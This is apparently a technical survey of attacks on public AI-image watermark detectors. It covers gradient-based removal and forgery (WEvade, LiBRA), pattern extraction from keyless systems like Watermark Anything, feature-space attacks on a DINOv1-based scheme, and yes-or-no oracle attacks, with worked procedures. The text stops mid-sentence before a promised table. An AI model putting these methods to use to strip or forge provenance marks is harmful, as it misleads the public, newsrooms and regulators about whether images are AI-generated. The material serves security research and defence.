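# Attacks on publicly released image watermark detectors

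## What an image watermark detector does and why it might be published

An image watermark is a pattern in a picture's pixels that is too faint for people to see but that software can detect. Companies that run image generators add watermarks so that others can tell a picture came from an AI model. Because the pattern is in the pixels, it can survive a screenshot or a re-save, which would strip signed metadata from the file. In a watermarking system, an algorithm or neural network called the embedder adds the watermark, and a detector checks whether a picture has one.

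Until October 2026, Google let only selected testers use its detector portal; now anyone who signs in can use it. Adobe, Meta and Microsoft have put complete detectors online for download. Public access lets people check images for watermarks, but it also lets attackers alter an image, see the detector's result, and learn which changes make it fail.

### Payloads and thresholds

Developers of recent systems usually train the embedder and the detector together. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this for its watermark, SynthID. The embedder slightly alters a training image, which then undergoes a random transformation, such as a crop, a rotation or JPEG compression. The detector has to distinguish the result from unmarked images transformed in the same way. Training lowers the detector's error rate while keeping the difference between the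 original and marked images under a fixed limit. These aims conflict because a stronger pattern survives more editing but is easier to see.

Many watermarks also carry a payload, a string of bits that can show, for instance, which model or which customer produced the picture. A detector that reads out the payload is called a decoder. Researchers call a watermark with a payload multi-bit, and one that can only be present or absent zero-bit. A provider can also use a multi-bit watermark to test only for presence, by embedding the same known payload in every picture and counting how many of the decoded bits match it. SynthID's network instead computes one score for presence and a separate score for each bit of the payload.

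Counting matches requires a threshold, and a little arithmetic shows where to put it. Take a payload of 100 bits. A decoder outputs 100 bits for any picture, including one that nobody marked; suppose that on unmarked pictures each bit agrees with the known payload by the toss of a fair coin. On average 50 bits will match, with a standard deviation of 5. The chance of at least *k* matches is

P(at least *k*) = [C(100, *k*) + C(100, *k*+1) + … + C(100, 100)] / 2¹⁰⁰,

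where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of 100. For *k* = 73 this comes to about 2.3 in a million, and for *k* = 74 to about 0.8 in a million. A provider that wants a false positive rate (the share of unmarked images that the detector wrongly flags) below one in a million therefore sets the threshold at 74.

If the decoder reads all 100 bits of a marked picture correctly, an attacker has to spoil only 27 of them to evade detection. The bit accuracy, which is the share of payload bits that the decoder reads correctly, is then 73%. That is far above the 50% expected by chance, but the detector no longer reports a watermark. The detection threshold also depends on the length of the payload. At the same false positive rate, a 32-bit payload needs 30 matches, or 94%, while a 256-bit payload needs only about 65%. A bit accuracy of 80% after an attack can therefore mean that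 the removal succeeded in one system and failed in another.

Gowal and colleagues point out that the individual bits from a real decoder usually do not behave like fair coin tosses, and that false positive rates simulated on that assumption have misled people. They prefer to run the detector on *n* unmarked images and compare each new picture's score with the scores of those images. If *m* of them score at least as high as the new picture, its p-value is (1 + *m*)/(*n* + 1). Flagging only pictures whose p-value is at most α keeps the false positive rate at or below α, provided the *n* images resemble the ones that users submit. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so guaranteeing a false positive rate of one in a million takes about a million unmarked images.

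Researchers commonly express how much a watermark or an attack changes a picture as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels (dB). For pictures whose grey levels run from 0 to 255,

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / *e*),

where *e* is the root mean square change per pixel, a kind of average that gives large changes extra weight. Higher values mean smaller changes, and every 6 dB halves *e*. At 42 dB the change is about 2 grey levels out of 255. At 60 dB it is about a quarter of one level, which in a file that stores whole numbers could mean that one pixel in fifteen moved by a single level and the rest stayed put.

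PSNR is a rough guide to what people notice. Gowal and colleagues showed raters marked and unmarked pictures one at a time and asked them to look for flaws. TrustMark-Q and the first version of Video Seal did poorly with the raters, although both did well on computed measures. These measures tend to miss flaws that are small but obvious.

### Removal, forgery and access

A deliberate change to an input, too small for a person to notice, can flip a neural network's answer. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. They have known about this weakness for more than a decade, and modern watermark detectors share it because they are neural networks.

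Removal means changing a watermarked image so that the detector no longer finds the watermark. It helps anyone who wants to pass off a generated picture as a photograph or as their own work. Forgery means making the detector find the watermark in an image the provider never marked. A politician caught on camera could forge a watermark onto the genuine photograph and dismiss it as AI-generated, and someone with a grudge against a provider could add its watermark to an incriminating picture. Forgery may do more harm per picture, because people treat the presence of a watermark as close to conclusive, while its absence proves little because most pictures never had one. Simons (2026) wrote in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that a SynthID watermark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file.

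An attacker's options depend on their access to the detector. With white-box access, the attacker has the detector's weights and can compute gradients, which give the direction and rate at which the detector's score moves as each pixel changes. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and see the detector's answer. If the answer is a numerical score, the attacker can tell whether each small change to the image helped. If it is only yes or no, the attacker learns nothing from a change until the answer flips, and so needs more attempts.

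An attacker with no-box access cannot use the detector, but can still run a marked picture through general image tools or compute the attack on a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target detector. An attack made on one model sometimes works on another, which researchers call transfer. Gowal and colleagues note that, at any level of access, an attack is much easier for someone who has the same picture with and without its watermark. Anyone with a copy of the embedder can make as many such pairs as they like.

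### Detectors open to the public in late 2026

Google's SynthID Detector portal opened to everyone in the first week of October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that it returns one of two results, "Watermark detected" or "Watermark not detected". For video and audio it also flags the segments that carry the mark, while for images it reports only whether the mark is present. According to Google's 2025 launch post, *SynthID Detector*, the version for early testers would also highlight the parts of the content most likely to carry the watermark. Users have to sign in, daily limits apply, and the terms forbid automated bulk checking. Google deletes each upload once the result is ready but keeps a fingerprint of it for 24 hours.

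The portal recognises watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow, so a negative result does not show that a person made the picture. Google also offers the check inside other products. *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) announced it for Google's chatbot in November 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* now lists Gemini, Search and Chrome. In these products, the user uploads a file, asks whether Google AI made or altered it, and learns whether the software found a watermark. Rijo reports Google's count of about a million verification requests a day. Google has also added an AI Content Detection API for businesses, which lets other companies' software submit files.

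OpenAI adopted SynthID for its images on 19 May 2026. Its announcement, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), also previewed a public page that checks for both SynthID and signed metadata. In July, OpenAI extended the watermark and the page to audio and opened an API. According to OpenAI, the page accepts images, audio files and PDFs, and reports which signals, if any, it found.

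OpenAI's developer documentation, *Content provenance*, describes the API's output more exactly. The SynthID part of a reply contains an outcome, either "detected" or "not_detected", and sometimes the name of the generating model and the time of generation, but no score. Strict rate limits apply, though organisations can ask for higher ones. Under the guidelines, users should not reverse-engineer, remove or evade a watermark through repeated queries. An attacker has no reason to follow that rule, so the practical obstacles are the rate limits and the lack of a score.

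With open-weight systems, by contrast, the user downloads the detector itself. In 2025, Gowal and colleagues compared several released models with SynthID-O, a variant of SynthID that Google offers to partners. They set every detector to a false positive rate of 0.1% averaged over the harshest versions of 30 common edits, such as crops, filters, added noise and compression.

| System | Developer | Payload | Marked images detected, edits of random strength | Marked images detected, harshest edits |
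|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustMark-Q | Adobe | 100 bits | 79% | 69% |
| InvisMark | Microsoft | 100 bits | 70% | 60% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | Meta | 256 bits | 89% | 77% |
| Watermark Anything | Meta | 32 bits | 91% | 83% |
| SynthID-O | Google DeepMind | 136 bits | 99.98% | 99.7% |

The figures come from SynthID's developers and cover ordinary editing, not attacks. TrustMark and InvisMark output the payload bits, which the tester compares with a known payload. Video Seal outputs a detection score as well as bits, but the score performed so badly in the released models that Gowal and colleagues counted matching bits instead. Watermark Anything outputs 32 bits and a map of the marked areas. Anyone who runs these models can also inspect the numbers behind the output and compute gradients, with no rate limit and no log on a company's server. Developers can't take the weights back, so copies from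 2025 still work as white-box targets even if the official download pages are removed.

### Reasons to publish

If only the provider can run the detector, everyone else has to trust the provider's results. A newspaper that holds a leaked photograph may be unwilling to upload it to the company whose model could have made it, but with a published detector it can check the photograph on its own computer. Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to run orders of magnitude more often than embedders, because social networks, search engines and collectors of training data will want to check most of what they handle. Software that these firms run themselves also suits that volume better than a service with a daily limit.

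Publication also helps different companies' systems work together. OpenAI's tool finds only OpenAI's signals, and Google's portal covers four companies. Someone with a picture of unknown origin would have to try one service after another, unless the detectors share a common interface or one program can run them all.

Publishing a detector also lets outsiders test it. Google's researchers could measure TrustMark, InvisMark and Meta's systems because anyone can download them, but Adobe or Microsoft would need a partnership with Google to test SynthID-O. Rijo found no accuracy rates in the portal's documents, so independent figures for SynthID would have to come from outside tests. Open weights let outsiders find flaws before a court or an election depends on a detector's results, but they also help attackers find those flaws.

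Legal duties have recently added to these reasons. California's AI Transparency Act began as SB 942 in 2024, and the legislature amended it through AB 853 in 2025. It came into operation on 2 August 2026, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. SB 1000, which rewrote much of the act, became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately.

SB 1000 requires every company with a generative AI system open to Californians to offer a free "disclosure verification tool", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The tool must let people upload a file or enter its URL and assess whether the company's system created or altered it. Companies may use a qualifying third-party tool. The older text called this an "AI detection tool" and applied only above one million monthly users.

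Companies may put reasonable limits on access to prevent malicious use, but they may not demand more personal information than compliance strictly requires. This restriction could make it harder to recognise one attacker using many accounts. An online service can meet all the duties that Morrison Foerster lists, and none of them requires companies to release weights.

In the European Union, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark the output of generative systems in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect it as artificial. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), this applies from 2 August 2026 for new systems and from 2 December 2026 for those on the market before August. The details are in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), whose working groups Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues chaired. According to the European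 Commission, signing is voluntary, about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that their measures are adequate.

Signatories commit to a free detection tool, open to the general public wherever the public may come across the content. They can supply it as a public specification, software or an online service, so the code permits the release of weights but doesn't require it. Where uncontrolled access could compromise the watermark, signatories must protect access using cybersecurity best practices, and the code encourages rate limits. Regulators, media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups must, however, have free access with no limit on volume. This is sensible for their work, but it makes a stolen newsroom account valuable to an attacker who needs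 thousands of detection results.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors interoperable. One way is a common interface that routes each query to the right detector. Another is a publicly readable "signpost" in the image that shows which detector to use. An earlier draft required a publicly readable watermark, as Freshfields notes, but the final text makes it one option among several.

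### The case for confidential weights

Gowal and colleagues explain why a provider might answer detector queries without releasing the weights. They describe training a detector to withstand worst-case attacks as a largely unsolved problem, and attempts tend to reduce accuracy or make the watermark more visible. Because Google runs SynthID on its own servers, it can pursue the more modest goal of making black-box attacks too expensive to carry out at scale. For openly released models, they nearly give up on preventing removal, because adversarial examples make it particularly easy. They focus instead on forgery, which providers can still hinder by carefully choosing payloads derived from private keys.

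Releasing one detector may also weaken those a company keeps private, because companies often build several from one family. Gowal and colleagues warn that an open detector could give attackers a good surrogate for the private one. A provider can update the detector on its servers at any time, but the damage is slow to undo because images already in circulation keep their watermark, and the European code requires any replacement detector to go on recognising them.

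A reasonable objection to keeping a detector secret comes from cryptography, where designers assume that an attacker knows the whole system except for a key, which is secret data, separate from the algorithm, that the owner can change after a leak. Most learned watermark detectors have no such key. Their weights have to stay secret instead, and one leak gives an attacker everything that publication would have given. Gowal and colleagues seem aware of this, since they test SynthID against stronger attackers than they expect to meet. Keeping the weights confidential also doesn't stop anyone from submitting images to the detector, which California law now requires companies to let the public do. The value of secrecy depends on how much harder an attack is for someone who can see only the detector's outputs.

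## Attacks with the detector's weights in hand

Someone who has downloaded a detector can turn removal into a minimisation problem and let a computer solve it. Call the marked image *x*, the detector's score *s*(*x*) and the threshold *τ*. The attacker wants the change *δ* that solves

minimise ‖*δ*‖ subject to *s*(*x* + *δ*) < *τ*.

Here ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change, measured either as the largest change to any single pixel or as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The second measure determines the PSNR. No formula gives the exact minimum for a neural network, but following the gradient leads to a good approximation.

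### The step, the projection and the stopping rule

Jiang, Zhang and Gong (2023), in *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content*, spelled out the procedure for watermark detectors. The attacker sets a limit *r* on how far any pixel may move and starts from *δ* = 0. A small step against the gradient ∇*s* lowers the score:

*δ* ← *δ* − *α* ∇*s*(*x* + *δ*),

where *α* sets the length of the step. If some pixel has now moved further than *r*, the attacker shrinks the whole of *δ* until the largest change equals *r*. With a limit of 2 grey levels and a largest change of 2.5, for example, every pixel's change shrinks by a fifth. This operation is the projection, and it keeps the picture close to the original. The attacker then runs the detector on the new picture and stops if the score is under the threshold. Otherwise the attacker computes a fresh gradient, because the slope is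 different at the new picture, and takes another step.

Jiang and colleagues repeat this loop to search for the smallest limit *r* at which the attack works. They lower *r* when the attack succeeds and raise it when the attack fails, halving the interval each time. The search finds a change that works, but it doesn't prove that no smaller one exists. A successful attack therefore sets an upper bound on a detector's resistance, while a failed one proves little because a better search might succeed.

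When a decoder outputs a payload, the attacker computes gradients from the continuous values that the network rounds to produce the bits. The rounded bits have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which doesn't show the attacker how to change the image. Anyone with the weights can read the continuous values.

Forgery uses the same loop as removal, but in the opposite direction. The attacker starts from an unmarked picture, steps along the gradient instead of against it, and stops once the score reaches the threshold. If the detector compares payload bits, the attacker also needs the provider's string, and can get it by decoding any picture the provider marked. Gong (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Watermark-based Detection of AI-generated Content*, called forgery "technically the same" as removal. It also takes similar effort. With a 100-bit payload and a threshold of 74 matches,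 the attacker has to correct about 24 of the bits decoded from an unmarked picture to forge a watermark, compared with spoiling 27 to remove one.

### A linear detector, by hand

A simple detector shows how small the change can be. Suppose that the score is the inner product of the image with a fixed vector *u* of length 1:

*s*(*x*) = *u* · *x* = *u*₁*x*₁ + *u*₂*x*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*x*ₙ,

where *n* is the number of pixels. A marked picture scores above the threshold by some margin *m* = *s*(*x*) − *τ*. Adding *δ* changes the score by *u* · *δ*, so the attacker needs *u* · *δ* to be −*m* (or a hair lower, to get strictly under the threshold). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of *δ* with a vector of length 1 can't be larger in size than ‖*δ*‖, so no change shorter than *m* can succeed. The change *δ* = −*mu* has length exactly *m*, and it lowers the score by *m*(*u* · *u*) = *m*.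 The smallest successful change is therefore as long as the margin. To forge a watermark on a picture that scores *m*′ below the threshold, the attacker adds *m*′*u*.

For a greyscale image of 512 × 512 pixels, a vector *u* whose entries are all +1/512 or −1/512 has length 1. If the margin is 256, the smallest change that removes the watermark moves each pixel by 256/512, or half a grey level, for a PSNR of 54 dB. Image files store whole numbers, so in practice the attacker would move half the pixels by one level each, for about 51 dB. Neither change would be visible.

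Randomly adding or subtracting half a level at each pixel changes the image by as much as the attack does, but it typically moves the score by only about 0.5 because most of the effects cancel out. The attacker's pattern moves the score by 256 because all 262,144 contributions have the same sign. A detector can therefore withstand noise that people can easily see and still fail after a change they can't see.

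A neural network's score is approximately linear close to any given picture, with the gradient in place of *u*. The distance to the threshold is then roughly the margin divided by the length of the gradient. Training on crops, compression and blur keeps the score high under those edits but does little to reduce the slope in the direction an attacker would choose.

### Flipping every bit, and why it can fail

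An obvious way to attack a payload decoder is to make it decode every bit incorrectly. Jiang and colleagues call this version of their attack WEvade-W-I. A detector that only counts matching bits then finds none and reports no watermark. However, zero matches out of 100 is as unlikely by chance as 100 out of 100, so a provider can use what the paper calls a double-tail detector, which flags an image if the bit accuracy is above *τ* or below 1 − *τ*.

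The second tail doubles the false positive rate, so the provider has to raise the threshold slightly. For a 100-bit payload and a false positive rate below one in a million, the threshold goes from 74 matches to 75, and the detector also flags pictures with 25 matches or fewer. For a 256-bit payload and a rate of one in 10,000, Jiang and colleagues report that the threshold rises from 61.3% to 62.1%. The detector defeats WEvade-W-I completely, because flipping every bit turns a bit accuracy of *a* into 1 − *a*, so any picture that was above *τ* before the attack is below 1 − *τ* after it.

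The attacker should therefore aim to match about 50% of the bits, as unmarked pictures do. Jiang and colleagues assume that the attacker has the decoder but doesn't know the provider's payload, so the attacker can't easily tell when half the bits are wrong. Their attack, WEvade-W-II, draws a random string of bits and changes the picture until the decoder outputs that string. A random string agrees with any payload on about half the bits.

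This choice makes the number of matches follow the same coin-toss distribution that the provider assumed for unmarked pictures when setting the threshold. A detector that only counts matches can therefore catch attacked pictures only about as often as it is expected to flag unmarked ones. For a 30-bit payload and a threshold of 83%, which corresponds to a false positive rate of about one in 10,000, the paper's formula guarantees the attacker a success rate of at least 99.97%. Lowering the threshold to 60% cuts the guarantee to 64%, but the detector would then wrongly flag at least a fifth of unmarked pictures.

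Jiang and colleagues tested their attacks on HiDDeN, a learned watermark from 2018 that carried 30 bits in this test, and UDH, which carried 256. They attacked 100 pictures from each of three photo collections, all scaled to 128 × 128 pixels. WEvade-W-I always evaded the ordinary detector but never the double-tail one, while the success rates of WEvade-W-II were close to the theoretical guarantee. JPEG compression, noise, blur and contrast changes removed no watermarks when limited to the same average perturbation as the attack. The team also trained detectors on pictures altered by its attack. Against these detectors, the attack needed larger changes but succeeded just as often.

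The pictures were small and the systems are now old, so the sizes of the changes may not carry over to current detectors. The argument about random strings doesn't depend on the size of the pictures or the age of the systems. The attack also doesn't depend on the threshold, which is useful against a public detector because each person who runs it may choose a different threshold. Jiang and colleagues also built a version of the attack that only queries the detector.

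### LiBRA

A random target string is more specific than it needs to be. It dictates every bit, although the attacker only cares how many of them match, and some bits may be much harder to flip than others. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LiBRA*, remove this restriction. For each bit, the decoder's continuous output gives a confidence between 0 and 1 that the bit agrees with the payload. LiBRA averages these confidences into a single number *c̄* and minimises

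(*c̄* − 0.45)²

together with penalties for visible changes. While the average is above 0.45 the gradient pushes it down, and if it falls below, the gradient pushes it back up. Any mix of right and wrong bits will do, so the optimiser can settle on the one that damages the picture least.

LiBRA also alters the picture indirectly. It first encodes the marked picture with a public autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers and rebuilds it. It then adjusts these numbers for 50 rounds, with no outer search for the smallest limit. For a 512 × 512 pixel colour picture, there are 48 times fewer numbers to adjust than if the attack changed the pixel values directly.

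Ye and colleagues tested 5,000 pictures on each of four released research systems, using a double-tail detector with a false positive rate of at most 1%. They compared LiBRA with an attack that works on the same compressed array but keeps pushing every bit towards the wrong value.

| System | Payload | Matches that pass as unmarked | Detection rate after flipping | Detection rate after LiBRA | PSNR after flipping | PSNR after LiBRA |
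|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature | 48 bits | 15 to 33 | 100% | 3% | 35.1 dB | 38.0 dB |
| YU1 | 100 bits | 37 to 63 | 100% | 0% | 26.9 dB | 29.9 dB |
| HiDDeN | 30 bits | 8 to 22 | 100% | 4% | 34.8 dB | 37.6 dB |
| MBRS | 64 bits | 22 to 42 | 100% | 5% | 35.0 dB | 37.3 dB |

A detector that checked only whether more than half the bits matched would have missed every attacked picture in the table, including those with flipped bits. A researcher who tested against that rule would have concluded that both attacks work equally well.

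The 1% false positive rate is far looser than a provider would accept, which makes the test harder for the attacker. On YU1, the detection rate after LiBRA was 21% at a 10% false positive rate, 6% at 5%, and zero at 1% and 0.1%. At a false positive rate of one in a million, an even wider range of matches would pass as unmarked.

Picture quality is less impressive. At 29.9 dB, the YU1 pictures changed by about 8 grey levels on average, which people may well notice. Much of the damage probably comes from the autoencoder. On Stable Signature, encoding and rebuilding the pictures without any attack removed none of the watermarks but lowered structural similarity to the originals to 0.976 (identical pictures score 1). LiBRA lowered it to 0.970.

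On Stable Signature, LiBRA is faster than WEvade-W-II and preserves image quality better, but it does not evade detection more often. LiBRA took 12.4 seconds per picture, compared with 24.8 for WEvade-W-II, and its structural similarity was 0.970, compared with 0.951. It left 3% of the pictures detectable, while the older attack left 2%.

Ye and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the provider's bit string or has a good estimate of it. They call the string a key, but it is what is usually called a payload, because every watermarked image carries it and the decoder reads it out. The assumption matters little, since the detection rate was 4% when the attack used a random string instead and 5% when it used an estimate with a fifth of its bits wrong.

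Steering the average confidence to a target can leave the watermark detectable. If 80 bits have a confidence of 0.55 and 20 have 0.05, the average is 0.45, but the decoder still reads 80% of the bits correctly. In the tests, at most 3% of the pictures on any system reached the target average and remained detectable.

Ye and colleagues tested LiBRA against a detector that also checks how widely the confidences of the individual bits are spread. This detector caught 64% of the attacked Stable Signature images. They then added a term to the attack that matches the spread to that of unmarked images, and the detection rate fell to 9% with hardly any loss of quality. Publishing a detector also reveals any such check, so an attacker can include the check in the optimisation.

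The four systems are all research models from before 2024, and none of them is TrustMark, InvisMark, Video Seal or SynthID. The results still fit the view of Gowal and colleagues at Google DeepMind that removal is almost impossible to prevent once the weights are public.

### The missing key

Besides the steep slope, the other cause of the weakness is that most learned watermarks have no key. *Pixel Seal* (2025) describes a system from Meta with the usual design, in which the embedder takes only an image and a message, and the extractor takes only an image. Anyone who holds the two networks can therefore do everything that the provider can.

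*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that watermarking by default breaks Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that only the key should need to stay secret. *Position* (2026), on watermarks for 3D scenes, argues that relying on a private detector without a key amounts to "security by obscurity". It describes the opposing view that a private detector needs no key, which saves developers the work of generating, distributing and replacing keys.

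*Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) shows that keeping part of the network secret gives little protection. Suppose a provider releases the embedder and most of the decoder but keeps the decoder's last layer private. The public part turns a picture into a list *z* of *L* numbers, and the secret layer turns *z* into payload bits through a linear formula, **W***z* + *b*. To recover that layer, the attacker must find *L* weights and one constant for each bit. The attacker marks *L* + 1 pictures with payloads they choose, runs the public part on each, and solves the resulting *L* + 1 equations for each bit. The attacker can then read another customer's payload from a single picture and put it on any number of others.

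Keyed designs for learned watermarks have only started to appear. *FiLM-CAM* (Kulthe, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a 100-bit key to rescale and shift the signals inside both the encoder and the decoder, and trains the decoder to output only zeros when it receives the wrong key. The team knows of no earlier learned system for watermarking finished images that controls access this way with a single model.

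### Repeated patterns in Watermark Anything

A system without a key also has nothing to vary its pattern between providers, so an attacker can learn the pattern by looking at it. In *Neural Watermarking*, Tarhini, Noirault and colleagues did this with Watermark Anything, Meta's 32-bit system. They used the public embedder and detector but not gradients, to show that gradients aren't necessary.

The team first converted 1,000 marked pictures to greyscale. The detection rate fell from 100% to zero, which suggested that the watermark was carried in the colour. They then marked pictures of random noise and compared the colour channels. In the first 20, a single mixture of red, green and blue accounted for 99.6% of the watermark's variation. Within that mixture, the watermark was a nearly regular pattern, which shows up as a few bright spots in the frequency spectrum.

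To remove the watermark, the team averaged the spectrum over 500 watermarked noise images with the same payload, discarded the weakest values, and subtracted the rest from each target image. The watermark remained detectable in about 25% of the images, at a PSNR above 35 dB. This method is cruder than a gradient attack, but it needs only one subtraction per image once the attacker has the average.

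Copying the watermark worked better. The team marked a plain grey picture, subtracted the grey, kept the strongest 40% of what was left and added it to other pictures. The detector flagged all the altered pictures, at 46.2 dB. Meta's embedder reached about 36.9 dB on the same task, so the forged watermark changed pictures about a third as much as the real one.

The team repeated both attacks using a single marked picture, without the embedder. They extracted a faint residue from the picture with a denoising filter and used it in place of the averaged spectrum. The removal attack left 20% of the pictures detectable at about 35 dB, and the copying attack succeeded on all pictures at 45.6 dB. These attacks only work on pictures with the same payload, as when a provider marks everything with one fixed string. The team also appears to have tuned the strength of the copied mark by checking it against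 the detector, which an attacker with only one picture couldn't do.

Bas and Butora, in *The AI Waterfall*, had found something similar in AudioSeal, a learned watermark for speech. Its mark was a narrow band of sound around a single frequency. Filtering out the band removed the watermark from 99.4% of 1,135 voice recordings, and adding a plain tone at that frequency made the detector flag 81.1% of unmarked ones. They attribute this to the training, which rewards a mark for being imperceptible and for surviving edits, but not for being hard to guess. A simple pattern that repeats everywhere meets both of the rewarded criteria well.

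### A secret key on top of a public network

A secret key gives little protection if the attacker can bypass it. In *Evaluation of Security of ML-based Watermarking*, Kinakh, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested a keyed watermark that relies on DINOv1, a public network that turns an image into features, numbers that describe what the image shows. The key generates a secret direction in the space of these features. The provider marks an image by altering it in gradient steps until its features lean towards that direction, and the detector flags any image whose features lean far enough that way. For a payload, the key generates one direction per bit, and the decoder reads each bit by checking which side of its direction the features lie on.

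The attacker in this study knew neither the key nor the payload and never used the detector. To copy a watermark, the attacker ran a watermarked picture through DINOv1, then altered an unmarked picture until its feature vector pointed in the same direction as the watermarked picture's. The detector's result depends only on the features, so it is the same for both pictures, whichever secret direction the detector uses.

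Kinakh and colleagues tested this attack on 800 high-resolution photographs with 10 different keys. It copied marks without a payload every time, even with the detector set to a false positive rate of one in 10 million. It also copied payloads of 10 to 100 bits with under 1% of the bits wrong at 45 dB, a smaller change to the image than the watermark's own 42 dB.

To remove the mark, the attacker pushed the features away from those of the marked picture, or towards those of a heavily smoothed copy that no longer carried the mark. Both methods made the detector miss almost every picture at 41 dB or below. Steering towards the smoothed copy also reduced bit accuracy to about chance, at around 39 dB. Kinakh and colleagues studied only one feature network, DINOv1, and advise against using it for watermarking. They conclude that if other public networks behave the same way, none of them can serve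 as the basis of a watermark.

Gesny and Giboulot explain such results by separating two properties that researchers often conflate. They define watermarking security as meaning that an attacker who collects many marked pictures still can't work out the key well enough to forge a mark. Adversarial robustness means that an attacker can't use small, chosen changes to a picture to control the output of the network that extracts its features. The attack on the DINOv1 watermark exploited its lack of robustness and did not target its key. Their own keyed system, SNW, addresses only security, and they leave robustness to other research. They say older handcrafted schemes, such as the keyed Broken Arrows watermark, are far less vulnerable to attacks both with and without the weights.

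## Attacks that only ask the detector questions

Researchers have known since the late 1990s that an attacker can defeat a watermark detector without seeing inside it. At the time, film and music companies wanted players that would look for a watermark and refuse to play an illegal copy. Each buyer would then own a sealed detector and could run it as often as they liked, getting a yes-or-no result each time. Researchers called such a device an oracle. An oracle attack uses its results to remove or forge a watermark. An online checker for AI-generated images puts attackers in much the same position, except that its operator can count and record their queries.

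### The sensitivity attack

Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz described the first attack of this kind, and Ton Kalker developed it further. It targets detectors with a linear score. According to *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks*, by Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues, the attacker changes one component of the signal at a time and watches the output. This reveals the direction perpendicular to the detector's boundary, which is the set of images that score exactly at the threshold.

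In this example, the linear detector for 512 × 512 greyscale pictures from the previous section has a secret vector *u*. The attacker knows that every entry is +1/512 or −1/512, but not the sign at each pixel.

The attacker first needs a picture at the edge of detection. They take a marked picture and any picture that the detector doesn't flag, and plan a route from one to the other that changes one pixel by one grey level at a time. The route has at most 262,144 × 255 steps, or about 67 million, and somewhere along the way the detector's answer changes from yes to no. The attacker tests the picture halfway along, keeps the half whose two ends have different answers, and repeats. Because 2²⁶ is about 67 million, 26 queries are enough to find a single step at which the answer changes.

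The last flagged picture before that step is so close to the threshold that any drop in score changes the answer. The attacker darkens one pixel by one level. If the answer changes to no, that pixel's entry in *u* is positive, and if it stays yes, the entry is negative. The attacker restores the pixel and tests the next one. After 262,144 queries, they know *u* exactly and can do as well as an attacker who has the detector's weights, crossing the threshold with the smallest possible change. In the earlier example, that change was half a grey level per pixel, at 54 dB.

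A linear detector uses the same *u* for every picture, so the attacker only has to make these queries once and can then remove the watermark from any number of pictures or forge it on them. A neural network's gradient differs from picture to picture, so the attacker has to start again for each one. The number of queries per picture is therefore the relevant measure for modern detectors.

Later work dropped the assumption of a straight boundary. The Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack uses queries to estimate how the boundary slopes and curves near the current picture, then applies Newton's method, a standard minimisation procedure, to find a nearby picture on the other side. According to Tondi and colleagues, it needs no knowledge of how the detector decides, and it has both removed and forged watermarks in several schemes. Machine-learning researchers later independently developed much the same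 method. *SurFree* (2020), which presents a newer attack, points out that watermarking papers from 1997 onwards already contained all the elements, and that the popular HopSkipJump attack is "very similar" to Blind Newton.

### SDMI and BOWS

The first large public trial concerned music. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of record labels and electronics companies, gave the public about three weeks to defeat its candidate technologies. Entrants could submit an altered clip to an online oracle. A team led by Edward Felten of Princeton University reported defeating all four watermarks. The organisers had also supplied clips with and without the mark, and comparing them helped the team at least as much as the oracle did, so the episode is weak evidence of what queries alone can achieve.

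In the following years, two contests called Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS) asked contestants to remove a watermark from given pictures with as little damage as possible. An online detector told them whether they had succeeded. Tondi and colleagues report that blind oracle attacks removed the watermarks in both contests. The second contest used Broken Arrows, the handcrafted scheme with a secret key that Gesny and Giboulot consider harder to attack than newer learned systems. A key makes the watermark's pattern hard to guess, but attackers can still use the detector's answers to find the boundary between images it classifies as watermarked and those it doesn't.

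### A modern yes-or-no attack, step by step

Attacks on neural networks now follow a common plan. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), a paper on defending against these attacks, divides each round into estimating a direction, taking a step, and finding the decision boundary again. According to the paper, an attack usually needs hundreds to thousands of queries to succeed.

To remove a watermark, the attacker starts from a picture that already evades detection. Heavily compressing or blurring the marked picture usually produces one, though it looks terrible. The attacker then blends this damaged picture with the undamaged marked one and uses a binary search to find the mixture at which the detector's answer changes. If an even blend evades detection, the attacker next tries one with more of the undamaged picture, and if not, one with less. Ten queries locate the change to within a thousandth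 of the distance between the two pictures.

At this point a tiny change can determine whether the detector answers yes or no. The attacker tries many faint random patterns, adding each one separately to the picture and submitting the result. They then add up the patterns that gave a no and subtract those that gave a yes. Most of the randomness cancels out, and the remaining sum points roughly away from the detected side. The attacker moves the picture in that direction, safely past the boundary, and then runs a new binary search back towards the clean marked picture. Each round normally ends closer to the clean picture than the last one, and the attacker stops when the damage is small enough or the queries run out.

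The linear detector gives an idea of what the queries buy. If the attacker tests *B* random patterns on a picture with *n* pixels, the cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true one is about

cos *θ* ≈ 0.80 / √(0.64 + *n*/*B*).

A change along the estimated direction must be 1/cos *θ* times as long as the ideal change to cross the boundary. For the 512 × 512 picture, this gives the following results.

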